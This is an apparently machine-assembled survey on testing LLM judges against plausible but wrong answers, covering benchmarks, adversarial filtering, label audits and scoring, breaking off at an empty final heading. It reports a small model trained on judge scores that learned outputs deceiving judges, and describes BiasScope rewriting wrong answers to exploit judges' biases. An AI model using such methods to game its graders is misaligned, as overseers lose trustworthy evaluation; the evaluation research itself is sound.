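# How well LLM judges resist plausible but inferior rival answers

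## LLM judges, rival answers and what it means to be fooled

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to assess answers, either by choosing the better of two or by deciding whether a single answer is correct. Suppose the question is what a 200-euro coat costs after a shop raises the price by 10% and then cuts the new price by 10%. One answer is just "198 euros". The other, set out in numbered steps, adds 20 euros to reach 220, takes off "the same 10%, or 20 euros", and concludes that the two changes cancel, so the coat costs 200 euros again. The longer answer is well organised and sounds confident, but it is wrong because 10% of 220 is 22.

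A rival answer is a plausible answer that is worse than the one it competes with, usually because it is wrong. A judge is fooled when it picks the rival answer. The generator is the model that wrote the rival answer. Surface quality covers an answer's length, formatting, fluency and confident tone, but not whether its content is right.

### Where the verdicts go

People turned to LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures are crude. Those measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that such counts work poorly for open-ended replies.

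Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of internet users, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the reply they prefer. Arena-Hard replaces these voters with an LLM judge, which compares a model's answers to 500 hard prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Running systems also use judges to choose among several answers or lines of reasoning that a model has sampled for the same problem, so the user sees only the chosen one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that rubric-based LLM grading, in which the judge scores a response against written criteria, is also used in health applications.

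The most far-reaching use of LLM judges is in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model being trained writes a group of responses to each query, a judge scores them against a rubric, and the training algorithm pushes the model towards the responses that scored above the rest of the group. A reward model similarly scores answers so that developers can train another model towards high scores.

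One mistaken verdict barely changes a leaderboard ranking, but when a judge selects among sampled answers, the user receives the wrong one. In training the error compounds, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge preferred. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct and so mislead the model being trained. Few systems have much protection against such errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections.

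### Two ways of asking, two ways of being wrong

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and scores, accepts or rejects it. A judge that only accepts or rejects answers is also called a verifier. With either method, the tester may also give the judge a trusted correct answer, called a reference answer. Pairwise judging picks up small differences more easily, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that the two methods can also disagree, since a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 but not prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

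A pairwise judge comparing a correct answer with a wrong one can fail only by choosing the wrong one, but a pointwise judge can fail either by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a wrong one. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the pointwise judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A hypothetical set of 4,000 answers shows why both rates are necessary.

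| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,552 | 148 | 3,700 |
| Wrong answers | 225 | 75 | 300 |

The judge in the table has a true positive rate of 96% (3,552 out of 3,700) and a true negative rate of 25% (75 out of 300). Its overall accuracy is about 91%, which is lower than the 92.5% a judge would score on the same set by accepting every answer. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would fall to 60.5%.

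These proportions come from a real study, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a larger share of both invalid and valid feedback than any other judge, which gave it the best true negative rate (53.5%) and the worst true positive rate (83.8%).

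That was a single task, and the models are now old. Judges lean towards acceptance on other tasks too, though less strongly. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the errors were wrong answers accepted. Newer and larger judges can score well overall and still do badly on some items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 classified 97% of all items correctly and Gemini 3.7 Flash 94%, but on one difficult subset they got only 63% and 34% right, and most of their mistakes there were too lenient.

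### Where rival answers come from

Many rival answers are honest mistakes, in which a model gets the answer wrong but writes it as fluently as a correct one. The invalid feedback in the programming study was of this kind. In ordinary use, judges are mostly given honest mistakes, but someone has to establish that they are mistakes. Jain and colleagues estimate that annotating the output of five of their generators took 200 person-hours.

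A tester can avoid much of that work by asking a model to write an answer with an error in it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers and had GPT-4o expand each correct answer into a short explanation, then write a flawed counterpart with one mistake of a chosen type: a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. When an error is planted, meaning put into an answer on purpose, the tester knows which answer is correct, but the mistake may not resemble the ones models make unprompted.

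Rewriting is a third source of rival answers. The tester takes a wrong answer and improves everything about it except its correctness. The same benchmark includes flawed answers padded to about twice their original length with no change in meaning. If a judge rejects the original flawed answer but prefers the padded version to the better answer, the padding is the likely explanation.

The remaining source is training. A model rewarded by a judge learns whatever raises the judge's score, whether or not it improves the answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the scores of an LLM judge. They then tested it on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the default judge. It beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above Gemini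 2.5 and o4-mini, both far more capable models. It did so with outputs that deceived the judges, including GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training.

Only some misleading answers are made to test whether the judge will fail, as when someone requests an error or has a wrong answer polished. Others arise without that aim, as when a model makes a mistake while solving a problem or a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, although such training may produce text as misleading as an adversary's. In every case, the judge must decide whether the text answers the question correctly. Text inserted to manipulate the judge directly is a different problem, which Li and colleagues treat as a vulnerability distinct from judges' ordinary biases.

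### MT-Bench and the case for trusting judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name, LLM-as-a-judge, and much of its popularity. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions. LLM judges then compared the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

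Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and agreement by chance would be 33%. A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another is a strong candidate to replace them at a fraction of the cost, and researchers in the field drew that conclusion. The figure of over 80% still appears in work from 2026, and *PromptOps* (2026) describes agreement with the intended evaluation policy, usually measured against human annotations, as a central quality criterion for a judge. It adds that a judge's agreement rate means little without the rate at which the annotators agree among themselves.

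The same GPT-4 judge that matched human voters 85% of the time was often fooled in a much smaller experiment in the same paper. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, in both orders, which made 20 trials. In 14 of them, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. It failed even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem alone first and then gave it its own solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. Ten questions are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, and GPT-4 has long been superseded.

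### LLMBar: when the attractive answer is the wrong one

Later in 2023, Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced LLMBar, a benchmark built around that gap, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs of outputs, and in each pair only one output follows the instruction. The natural set has 100 pairs from existing preference data, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand until one output in each pair was objectively better. The other 319 pairs form an adversarial set, in which the output that fails to follow the instruction tends to look better.

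The researchers built the largest group of adversarial pairs, 134 in all, by taking an instruction and searching the same dataset for a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction. The rival answer was an existing reply to the similar instruction, usually from a stronger model, so the judge had to choose between a plain response to the request and a more impressive response to a different one. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect output. This was hard even for GPT-4, whose attempts were mostly either correct or obviously wrong. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

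They then applied adversarial filtering, which keeps only the test items that a chosen model gets wrong. Four ChatGPT-based judges saw each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This makes the set unfair to ChatGPT in particular, so ChatGPT's scores on it are less informative than other judges' scores. The manual check that followed seems to have worked, since two experts who had not built the set agreed 95% of the time on a sample of 60 adversarial pairs.

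With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the right output in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones, where guessing would give 50%. It did worst on the group with neighbouring instructions, at 64.2%. The best prompt raised its adversarial score to 82.8% by combining explicit rules with criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote for each instruction. Two reward models of the time scored 31% and 38%, far enough below chance to show that they systematically favoured the rival answers.

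This test is still hard for small judges. *VERA* (2026) reports 65% on the adversarial set for a specially trained judge with 8 billion parameters and 70% for one with 14 billion. Both scores are clear gains over the judges' baselines but are still below GPT-4's 2023 score with a plain prompt.

### Why agreement with people does not show error detection

MT-Bench and LLMBar gave such different pictures of GPT-4 because they measure different things. MT-Bench's preference labels record which answer somebody liked. Often both answers are acceptable and the choice comes down to taste, such as a liking for more detail. Zeng and colleagues support this point with the low agreement among human annotators in earlier datasets. They compare MT-Bench's 63% with a chance level of 50%, but the 63% includes ties, so chance was 33%. Their point still holds, because agreement was 81% with ties excluded,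 which still leaves a good deal of room for taste.

A judge can reach 85% agreement with human voters, the same as GPT-4 on MT-Bench, without detecting a single error. If a test has 100 pairs, both answers might be sound in 90 of them, while in the other 10 one answer contains an error that the voters caught. A judge that sided with the voters in 85 of the 90 and picked the faulty answer in all 10 would score 85%. Agreement also depends on how far apart the models are in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when two models were close to nearly 100% when they were far apart, so a test full of lopsided pairs makes the judge look better than it is.

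The voters can also miss the error. Zeng and colleagues note that people, like LLM judges, often prefer the more engaging output. When both prefer the same inferior rival answer, the test counts the judge as correct. This may partly explain why weak and strong judges scored about the same on MT-Bench and two similar datasets, while their scores on LLMBar differed clearly.

Better human labels help, but a single agreement figure can still mislead. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) removed taste almost entirely by using trivia questions with reference answers. Human graders agreed with their own majority verdict on these more than 98% of the time. Some LLM judges that matched the human verdicts in over 90% of cases still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Their disagreements fell more on one side than the other, so they did not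 cancel out, and most of the judges tended to say "correct" when in doubt. Later test sets, such as *JudgeBench* (2024), therefore base their labels on whether an answer is objectively right.

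## Building a test set of plausible wrong answers

A test set for an LLM judge needs wrong answers that look right, and the tester has to be sure they are wrong. These needs conflict because a mistake subtle enough to fool a judge can also fool the person or program that labels the answers. Testers can use natural mistakes, planted errors or rewritten wrong answers, and each involves a different way of handling this conflict.

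### Pairing a model's right and wrong answers

*JudgeBench* collected natural mistakes without much human labour. It started from difficult questions whose answers a program can check. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, and the rest were logic puzzles, competition maths and programming-contest problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program marked every attempt. *JudgeBench* kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect attempts, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each.

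They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Their results broadly support this. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly by itself and, as a judge, picked the right answer in 56.6% of the pairs. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the coding pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly.

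The researchers drew both answers in a pair from one generator because a judge comparing answers from different generators can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to correctness. A weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could choose by style alone, and judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

The automatic marking program sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its format, so a judge could pick the answer marked correct just by noticing the other's odd format. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini extract the solution from each attempt and decide whether it was correct, whatever its format. They discarded every attempt on which GPT-4o-mini and the program disagreed. The finished set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

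This procedure controls style and gives each pair an objective label, but the tester does not choose the kind of mistake or know where it occurs in the answer. The check also covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right letter on a multiple-choice question through faulty reasoning is still labeled correct.

The difficulty of the pairs also depends on which model wrote the answers. To measure this, the researchers built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% when judging GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% when judging its own. Four other judges also did worse on Claude's pairs, but only by 1 to 7 points, so most of Claude's drop probably came from judging its own mistakes.

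### JudgeBench scores from 2024 to 2026

JudgeBench was very hard when it appeared, but the strongest judges have now nearly solved it. The original paper counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of the answers, or chose it in one order and called a tie in the other. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li and colleagues) required a correct verdict in both orders. Two newer studies scored more leniently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) showed each pair in only one order, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) averaged the judge's verdicts over both.

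| Judge | Year of result | Accuracy | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 2024 | 50.9% | Both orders right |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | 2024 | 56.6% | Both orders right |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 2025 | 80.9% | Both orders right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 86.8% | Both orders right |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 2026 | 93.1% | One order |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 2026 | 93.1% | Average of both orders |
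| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 2026 | 94.7% | Average of both orders |

The original paper is too harsh in describing GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing. A judge that guessed separately in each order would be right both times in only a quarter of the pairs, so GPT-4o's 50.9% shows some ability.

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 94.7%, so it gets about 19 of the 350 pairs wrong, which is too few to distinguish it reliably from its closest rivals. The test still separates cheaper judges. Subramanian reports 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 70.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers also remain harder than those built from GPT-4o's. In Subramanian's tests, four decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text, scored 81.1% to 84.6% on GPT-4o's pairs and 73.7% to 78.3% on Claude's.

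### Planting one error

A tester who wants to know which mistakes a judge misses has to choose which mistakes to plant. Li and colleagues did this in JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, a benchmark that appeared in October 2026 and has 2,092 pairs of sound and deliberately flawed answers. The questions come from six public sources covering medicine, law, school maths, science, logical fallacies and common misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote each flawed answer and expanded most of the sound ones to three to five sentences.

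Each of the four error types accounts for 523 pairs. A fabricated fact is one plausible but unsupported claim, such as an invented statistic or mechanism. A reversed relationship might swap cause and effect while the wording stays almost the same. An overclaim makes a qualified statement absolute by removing its hedges. An omission deletes one essential condition, such as which patients a treatment is unsafe for, but the prose still seems complete.

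Because a requested error may not be subtle, a separate GPT-4o call rated each flawed answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that only an expert would notice the error. If the answer scored below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. In the end, 431 of the 2,092 answers (20.6%) still scored below 4, and in more than half of these the error was an omission. One of the researchers read all 431, confirmed that each contained the intended error and kept them in the set. Leaving them out changed no judge's score on any measure by more than 2.4 points.

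The subtlety rating is a weak guide to difficulty. Its rank correlation with the judges' success was −0.115, where −1 would mean that success always fell as subtlety rose and 0 would mean no relationship. The human check also covered the answers that needed it least, because an answer in which GPT-4o failed to insert an error would look very subtle and could easily pass the filter. The three quality checks that Li and colleagues list do not include a human reading of the 1,661 answers that passed.

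GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each pair. The polished version has a more formal and authoritative tone and stays within 20% of the original length. The padded version lengthens only the flawed answer, to between 1.7 and 2.3 times its original length. Including the plain version, there are 6,276 pairs, and every judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

GPT-4o gained no obvious advantage from having written the errors, since it ranked sixth of the seven judges tested. But the scores do depend on which model wrote the errors, since those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for a sample of the same questions were harder for every judge.

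### Rewriting an answer that is already wrong

A tester who rewrites wrong answers needs some idea of what judges favor. Researchers have usually relied on a list of known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for new biases. Its system, BiasScope, uses a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a teacher to analyze a smaller judge. The system starts with a library of seven known biases and repeats the following steps up to four times.

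1. The teacher takes a large set of labelled pairs and rewrites each rejected answer to appeal to one bias drawn at random from the library. It tries to keep the wrong conclusion.
2. The judge compares each rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice.
3. For each pair that the judge gets wrong, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to draw out more mistakes.
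4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias that seems to lie behind each wrong choice and merges duplicates.
5. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to appeal to it. If the judge then makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias joins the library.

Lai and colleagues ran this on seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. One was overvaluing new or unusual information. The rewrites raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points in maths, where the judges had originally made the fewest errors.

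The counts of biases are less reliable than the average effect because the fifth step kept any bias that increased errors at all. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, a bias that the teacher called "moral licensing" qualified because it raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. In later rounds, this judge's error rate was 37.1% even on the untouched pairs.

### How JudgeBench-Pro was made

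Lai and colleagues then used the rewriting step to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They started with all 620 JudgeBench pairs, 350 from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher rewrote each wrong answer once for each of ten biases that BiasScope had found in its smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gave 6,200 pairs.

The researchers then showed every pair to a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B, in both orders and kept only the pairs it got wrong both times. That left 1,341 pairs, or 22% of the rewrites. Four trained annotators checked whether the two answers in each pair really differed. At least two of them judged each pair independently, and for code and open-ended questions they also consulted three strong models. The annotators' agreement with each other was very high, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Removing the 163 pairs in which the two answers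 agreed left 1,178 in the final benchmark.

The rewritten answers in the final set are only 8.4% longer than the originals, at 488 tokens (word fragments) against 450. Lai and colleagues also tested whether extra length explained the judges' errors and concluded that it was not the main cause.

| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
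| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate rose by 25.9 points, and three of the five judges did worse than chance. Text based on biases found in a very small model therefore also misled much larger ones. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was by far the most robust. It got only 2.0% of the reasoning pairs wrong, down from 5.3% on the original benchmark. Most of its errors were on knowledge questions, where it got 30.5% wrong.

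### What adversarial filtering does to a score

JudgeBench-Pro is a stress test because Lai and colleagues kept only rewrites that Qwen3-32B misjudged every time, a step called adversarial filtering. GPT-4o's 74.7% error rate therefore applies to these selected cases, not to polished wrong answers in general. GPT-4o misjudged about 880 of the 1,178 remaining rewrites, but the researchers do not report how it did on the 4,859 they discarded because Qwen3-32B judged them correctly at least once. Its error rate over all 6,200 rewrites could be anywhere from about 14%, if it judged all the discarded ones correctly, to over 90%, if it judged none of them correctly.

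Filtering also makes it hard to tell how much the rewriting itself raised the error rate. Even if the teacher had returned every wrong answer unchanged, Qwen3-32B would have misjudged some pairs in both orders, because some of the questions are too hard for it. The filter would have kept those pairs, and other judges would have found many of them hard too, so the error rate would still have risen. The 25.9-point rise therefore includes both this selection effect and the effect of the rewriting. When Lai and colleagues tested their small judges on unfiltered rewrites, the average rise was only 6.9 points. The comparison is rough because the judges and most of the biases were different, but it suggests that selection accounts for a good part of the larger figure.

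The choice of filtering model also affects the scores. Qwen3-32B would score close to zero on JudgeBench-Pro by construction, and a judge that shares its weaknesses will look worse than an equally good judge with different ones. ChatGPT is at the same disadvantage on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. JudgeBench-Pro's 1,178 pairs are also not independent tests, because up to ten can come from the same JudgeBench question.

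Filtering is still useful when a test has become too easy. On Li and colleagues' JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so they made two harder subsets in different ways. The first, Hard-Empirical, contains the 245 pairs that at least one of their seven judges got wrong. This is adversarial filtering, but the judges used to select the pairs were also the ones tested, so their scores are partly circular.

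The second subset, Hard-Constructed, was built without looking at any judge's errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 288 pairs and tried to make each one harder to judge by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true and useful statements to the flawed one, leaving the planted error in place. This worked for 139 pairs. The judge then has to weigh a small flaw against a serious one, as it often must in practice, but the label now depends on someone's view of which flaw is worse.

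The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 27% on the filtered subset and 51% on the constructed one, while the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90% and 76%. Part of the difference comes from the mix of errors, since fabricated facts make up 62% of the filtered subset and 28% of the constructed one. But a filter that keeps any pair missed by at least one judge will mostly collect the weakest judge's mistakes, which exaggerates the gap between that judge and the best one.

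Filtered sets can still rank judges. When Li and colleagues tested seven judges, strict accuracy fell by 15 to 51 points from JudgeBench to JudgeBench-Pro, but the order of the judges did not change. Testers can use such a set to compare judges or look for weaknesses. To estimate how often a judge will fail in ordinary use, they need an unfiltered sample of the answers it will see.

### Checking that the wrong answer is wrong

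Every construction method produces some bad labels. A generator may correct a mistake while rewriting an answer, or an automatic marker may reject a correct answer. To check for this, Lai and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to compare the final answers in each pair. The rejected answer matched the chosen one in 40 of 610 original JudgeBench pairs (6.6%) and in 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%). Most of the problem therefore predated the rewriting, which added about two percentage points. If 6.6% of the pairs really contain equivalent answers, a flawless judge could only guess on them and would average about 97%, not far above the best current results.

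Adversarial filtering tends to concentrate such pairs. If the "wrong" answer is actually right, a good judge may well choose it, and the filter records a mistake and keeps the pair. More aggressive filtering therefore makes a human check more necessary. In JudgeBench-Pro, the annotators found matching answers in 163 of the 1,341 filtered pairs, or 12.2%, compared with the 8.5% that GPT-OSS-120B had found in its unfiltered sample. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a model rather than people made the earlier count, but the rise is in the expected direction.

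The chosen answer can be the faulty one, too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe a question about business etiquette in Japan for which the supposedly better answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. They looked for such cases in seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, by studying how 114 models had answered 20,986 items. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and psychological tests, models the chance that a test-taker gives the answer marked as correct:

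P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty, and a sets how steeply it rises. The chance that a very weak model matches the label is c, and the chance that an extremely strong one does is d. On a sound item, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well each version explained the models' answers. If the version with d at 0 fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the label, which suggests that the label is wrong. Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside matters of taste.

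GPT-5.4 produced these percentages by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so they measure agreement with strong models more than the truth. A wrong answer persuasive enough to fool strong judges more often than weak ones would produce the same pattern as a bad label. Deleting every flagged item would therefore remove the most valuable test items along with the mislabeled ones, so a person should check each flagged item before deleting it.

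Land and Bikel also read flagged items to find the sources of the errors. The most common source was the rule for constructing the items. RM-Bench, for example, makes some correct answers so brief that a detailed rival with a small planted flaw may be the better response. Other errors came from MMLU-Pro, which has some wrong answer keys that were copied into benchmarks built from it. A third group of items had no single best answer.

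Bad labels can change which judge looks better. Li, Miao and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a fast decision model, on several benchmarks. A reviewer who could see neither the labels nor the verdicts then examined the items that either judge had got wrong in a sample of 990. The worst labels were in HaluEval, which tests whether a given text supports an answer. Both judges had apparently misjudged 26 HaluEval answers, but the text did not support the labels on 24 of them. Correcting the labels on a sample of 240 answers cut GPT-6's errors from 32 to 4 and JEV's from 30 to 10, which moved GPT-6 from slightly behind JEV to clearly ahead.

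JudgeBench's labels were more reliable, though not perfect. GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 of its 350 pairs, and their scores imply that the labels matched GPT-6's choice on 60 of these and JEV's on 9. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and JEV on one, and could not decide the other 11. The reviewer therefore left at least 8 of GPT-6's 24 apparent errors unconfirmed. When scores are this high, a tester has to read each remaining error before drawing any conclusions from them.

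An audit that covers only a judge's apparent errors favors the judge, because correcting those labels can raise its score but never lower it. Wrong labels that the judge agreed with stay in place. Li, Miao and colleagues added 20 control items to their review, but a larger random sample of items where the judges agreed with the labels would show how many of those labels are wrong. A judge can also score higher by agreeing with wrong labels. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The first model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

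### One generator per pair or two

To test whether a judge can detect errors, it is safer to generate both answers with the same model. The answers then tend to have similar vocabulary, length and argument structure, so the judge has little to go on except the content. The tester can also change the presentation afterwards. For this reason, Li and colleagues polished and padded answers from JudgeBench but not from MT-Bench, whose pairs come from different models. Rewriting the MT-Bench answers would have mixed new style differences with existing ones, and could have made the labels invalid because people had voted on the original wording.

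But in practice, judges often have to compare answers from different models, as on leaderboards. A weaker model's plain, correct answer may then be paired with a stronger model's impressive but wrong one. The largest group of adversarial pairs in LLMBar is designed to imitate this situation. A test that uses one model to generate both answers in each pair omits it, so a judge could do well on that test and still be swayed by a stronger model's better writing.

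A tester who needs two generators can reduce the confusion by having each model supply both correct and wrong answers. For each question, one pair sets a correct answer from the first model against a wrong one from the second, and another pair reverses the roles. If the judge does well on one kind of pair and badly on the other, it is probably responding to which model wrote the answer or to how convincing that model's wrong answers are. Adding pairs in which both answers come from the same model helps to separate these explanations. Both models must have given both a right and a wrong answer to each question, which rules out many questions.

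### Natural or planted errors

Natural errors represent what a judge will see in use only if the model that generated them resembles the models being judged. Labelling them usually requires a program that can check the final answer, so natural test sets lean heavily towards maths, code and exam questions. Planted errors can go into medical or legal explanations that no program can mark. A planted set can also balance the types of error, so that rare but serious mistakes, such as a missing safety warning, appear often enough to measure. Because this changes how common each type is, the overall score doesn't show how often a judge will fail in practice.

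The choice between natural and planted errors can decide which judge looks best. On JudgeBench's natural errors, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strict accuracy of 86.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.3%. On the planted errors of JUDGEREVA-STANDARD, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%. Doing well on JudgeBench depends on solving hard problems, while doing well on the planted set depends more on reading a short explanation closely and noticing what is false or missing. A team should give more weight to the first kind of test if its judge will mark solutions to difficult problems, and to the second if it will review medical or legal advice. In either case, the team can find out whether the public benchmark resembles the mistakes its judge will face by collecting a few hundred errors from its own generator and having people who know the subject check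 them.

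## Running and scoring the test

The same judge can get quite different scores on the same pairs, depending on how the tester words the prompt, treats ties and combines the results from the two answer orders. A tester should settle these choices before looking at any results, because afterwards they could easily favor the rules that give the judge a higher score.

### Settling the protocol

Li and colleagues gave all seven judges the same prompt on all six benchmarks. Each judge had to compare two answers on overall quality, meaning accuracy, completeness and reliability, and write a brief explanation followed by a verdict of A or B. The researchers deliberately left out detailed criteria, because a rubric would have built their own view of what matters into the test. A team that already uses a judge should instead test it with the prompt they normally use, including any rubric.

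The test format should also match how the judge will be used. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked judges first on choosing between two conversations, then on scoring each conversation from 1 to 10. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, so a judge that does well in one format may do noticeably worse in the other.

In a pairwise test, the judge should compare every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because many judges favour the answer in one position. If the budget allows only one run, putting the answers in random order keeps this preference from distorting the average, but the tester cannot tell which verdicts were due to position.

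The way ties are counted can change a judge's score a great deal. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 49 pairs of responses that GPT-4.1-nano had scored, treating GPT-5's scores as correct. GPT-4.1-nano gave both responses the same score in 23 pairs and chose correctly in 22 of the other 26. Its accuracy is therefore 84.6% if ties are excluded, 68.4% if each tie earns half a point and 44.9% if ties count as errors. The 84.6% figure is the least informative because 18 of the 26 untied pairs included a response from a deliberately unhelpful model. The judge got all 18 of those right but only four of the other eight. If one answer in each pair is known to be wrong, a tie means that the judge missed the error, so the tester should either forbid ties or report how often they occur.

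If a verdict is missing because the provider's service failed, the tester can try again and leave out any pairs that still have no verdict. Li and colleagues got no usable verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 137 of 6,276 pairs, mostly because of rate limits. The judge's strict accuracy was 86.5% on the rest, and would be between 84.6% and 86.8% on the full set, whatever the missing verdicts were. But if the judge answered and the scoring program could not read the verdict, it should count as wrong unless the system in actual use would ask again, because otherwise a judge could raise its score by giving unreadable verdicts on the hardest pairs.

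Verdicts can also vary from run to run. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where the provider allowed it. Elsewhere, the tester can run each pair several times and average the results. If B is the variance between questions, W the variance between runs on the same question, n the number of questions and k the number of runs, the variance of the average score is:

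(B + W/k) / n

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both, so new questions help more for the same number of judge calls. Repeats are mainly useful when the questions have run out or when the tester wants to know how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Taking a majority vote over the runs tests the combined verdict instead of the single verdict that users would get.

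Every score needs a confidence interval. Li and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing items at random from the test set with replacement and recalculating the score 1,000 times. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, GPT-4o's strict accuracy of 51.1% had a 95% interval of 46 to 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 36.7% on 30 omission errors had an interval of 23 to 52%, which is too wide to separate it from most other judges. When a test has several versions of one question, the tester should draw all the versions together, since treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. To compare two judges, the tester should draw the same questions for both and calculate the difference between their scores each time.

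### What a judge can score without reading

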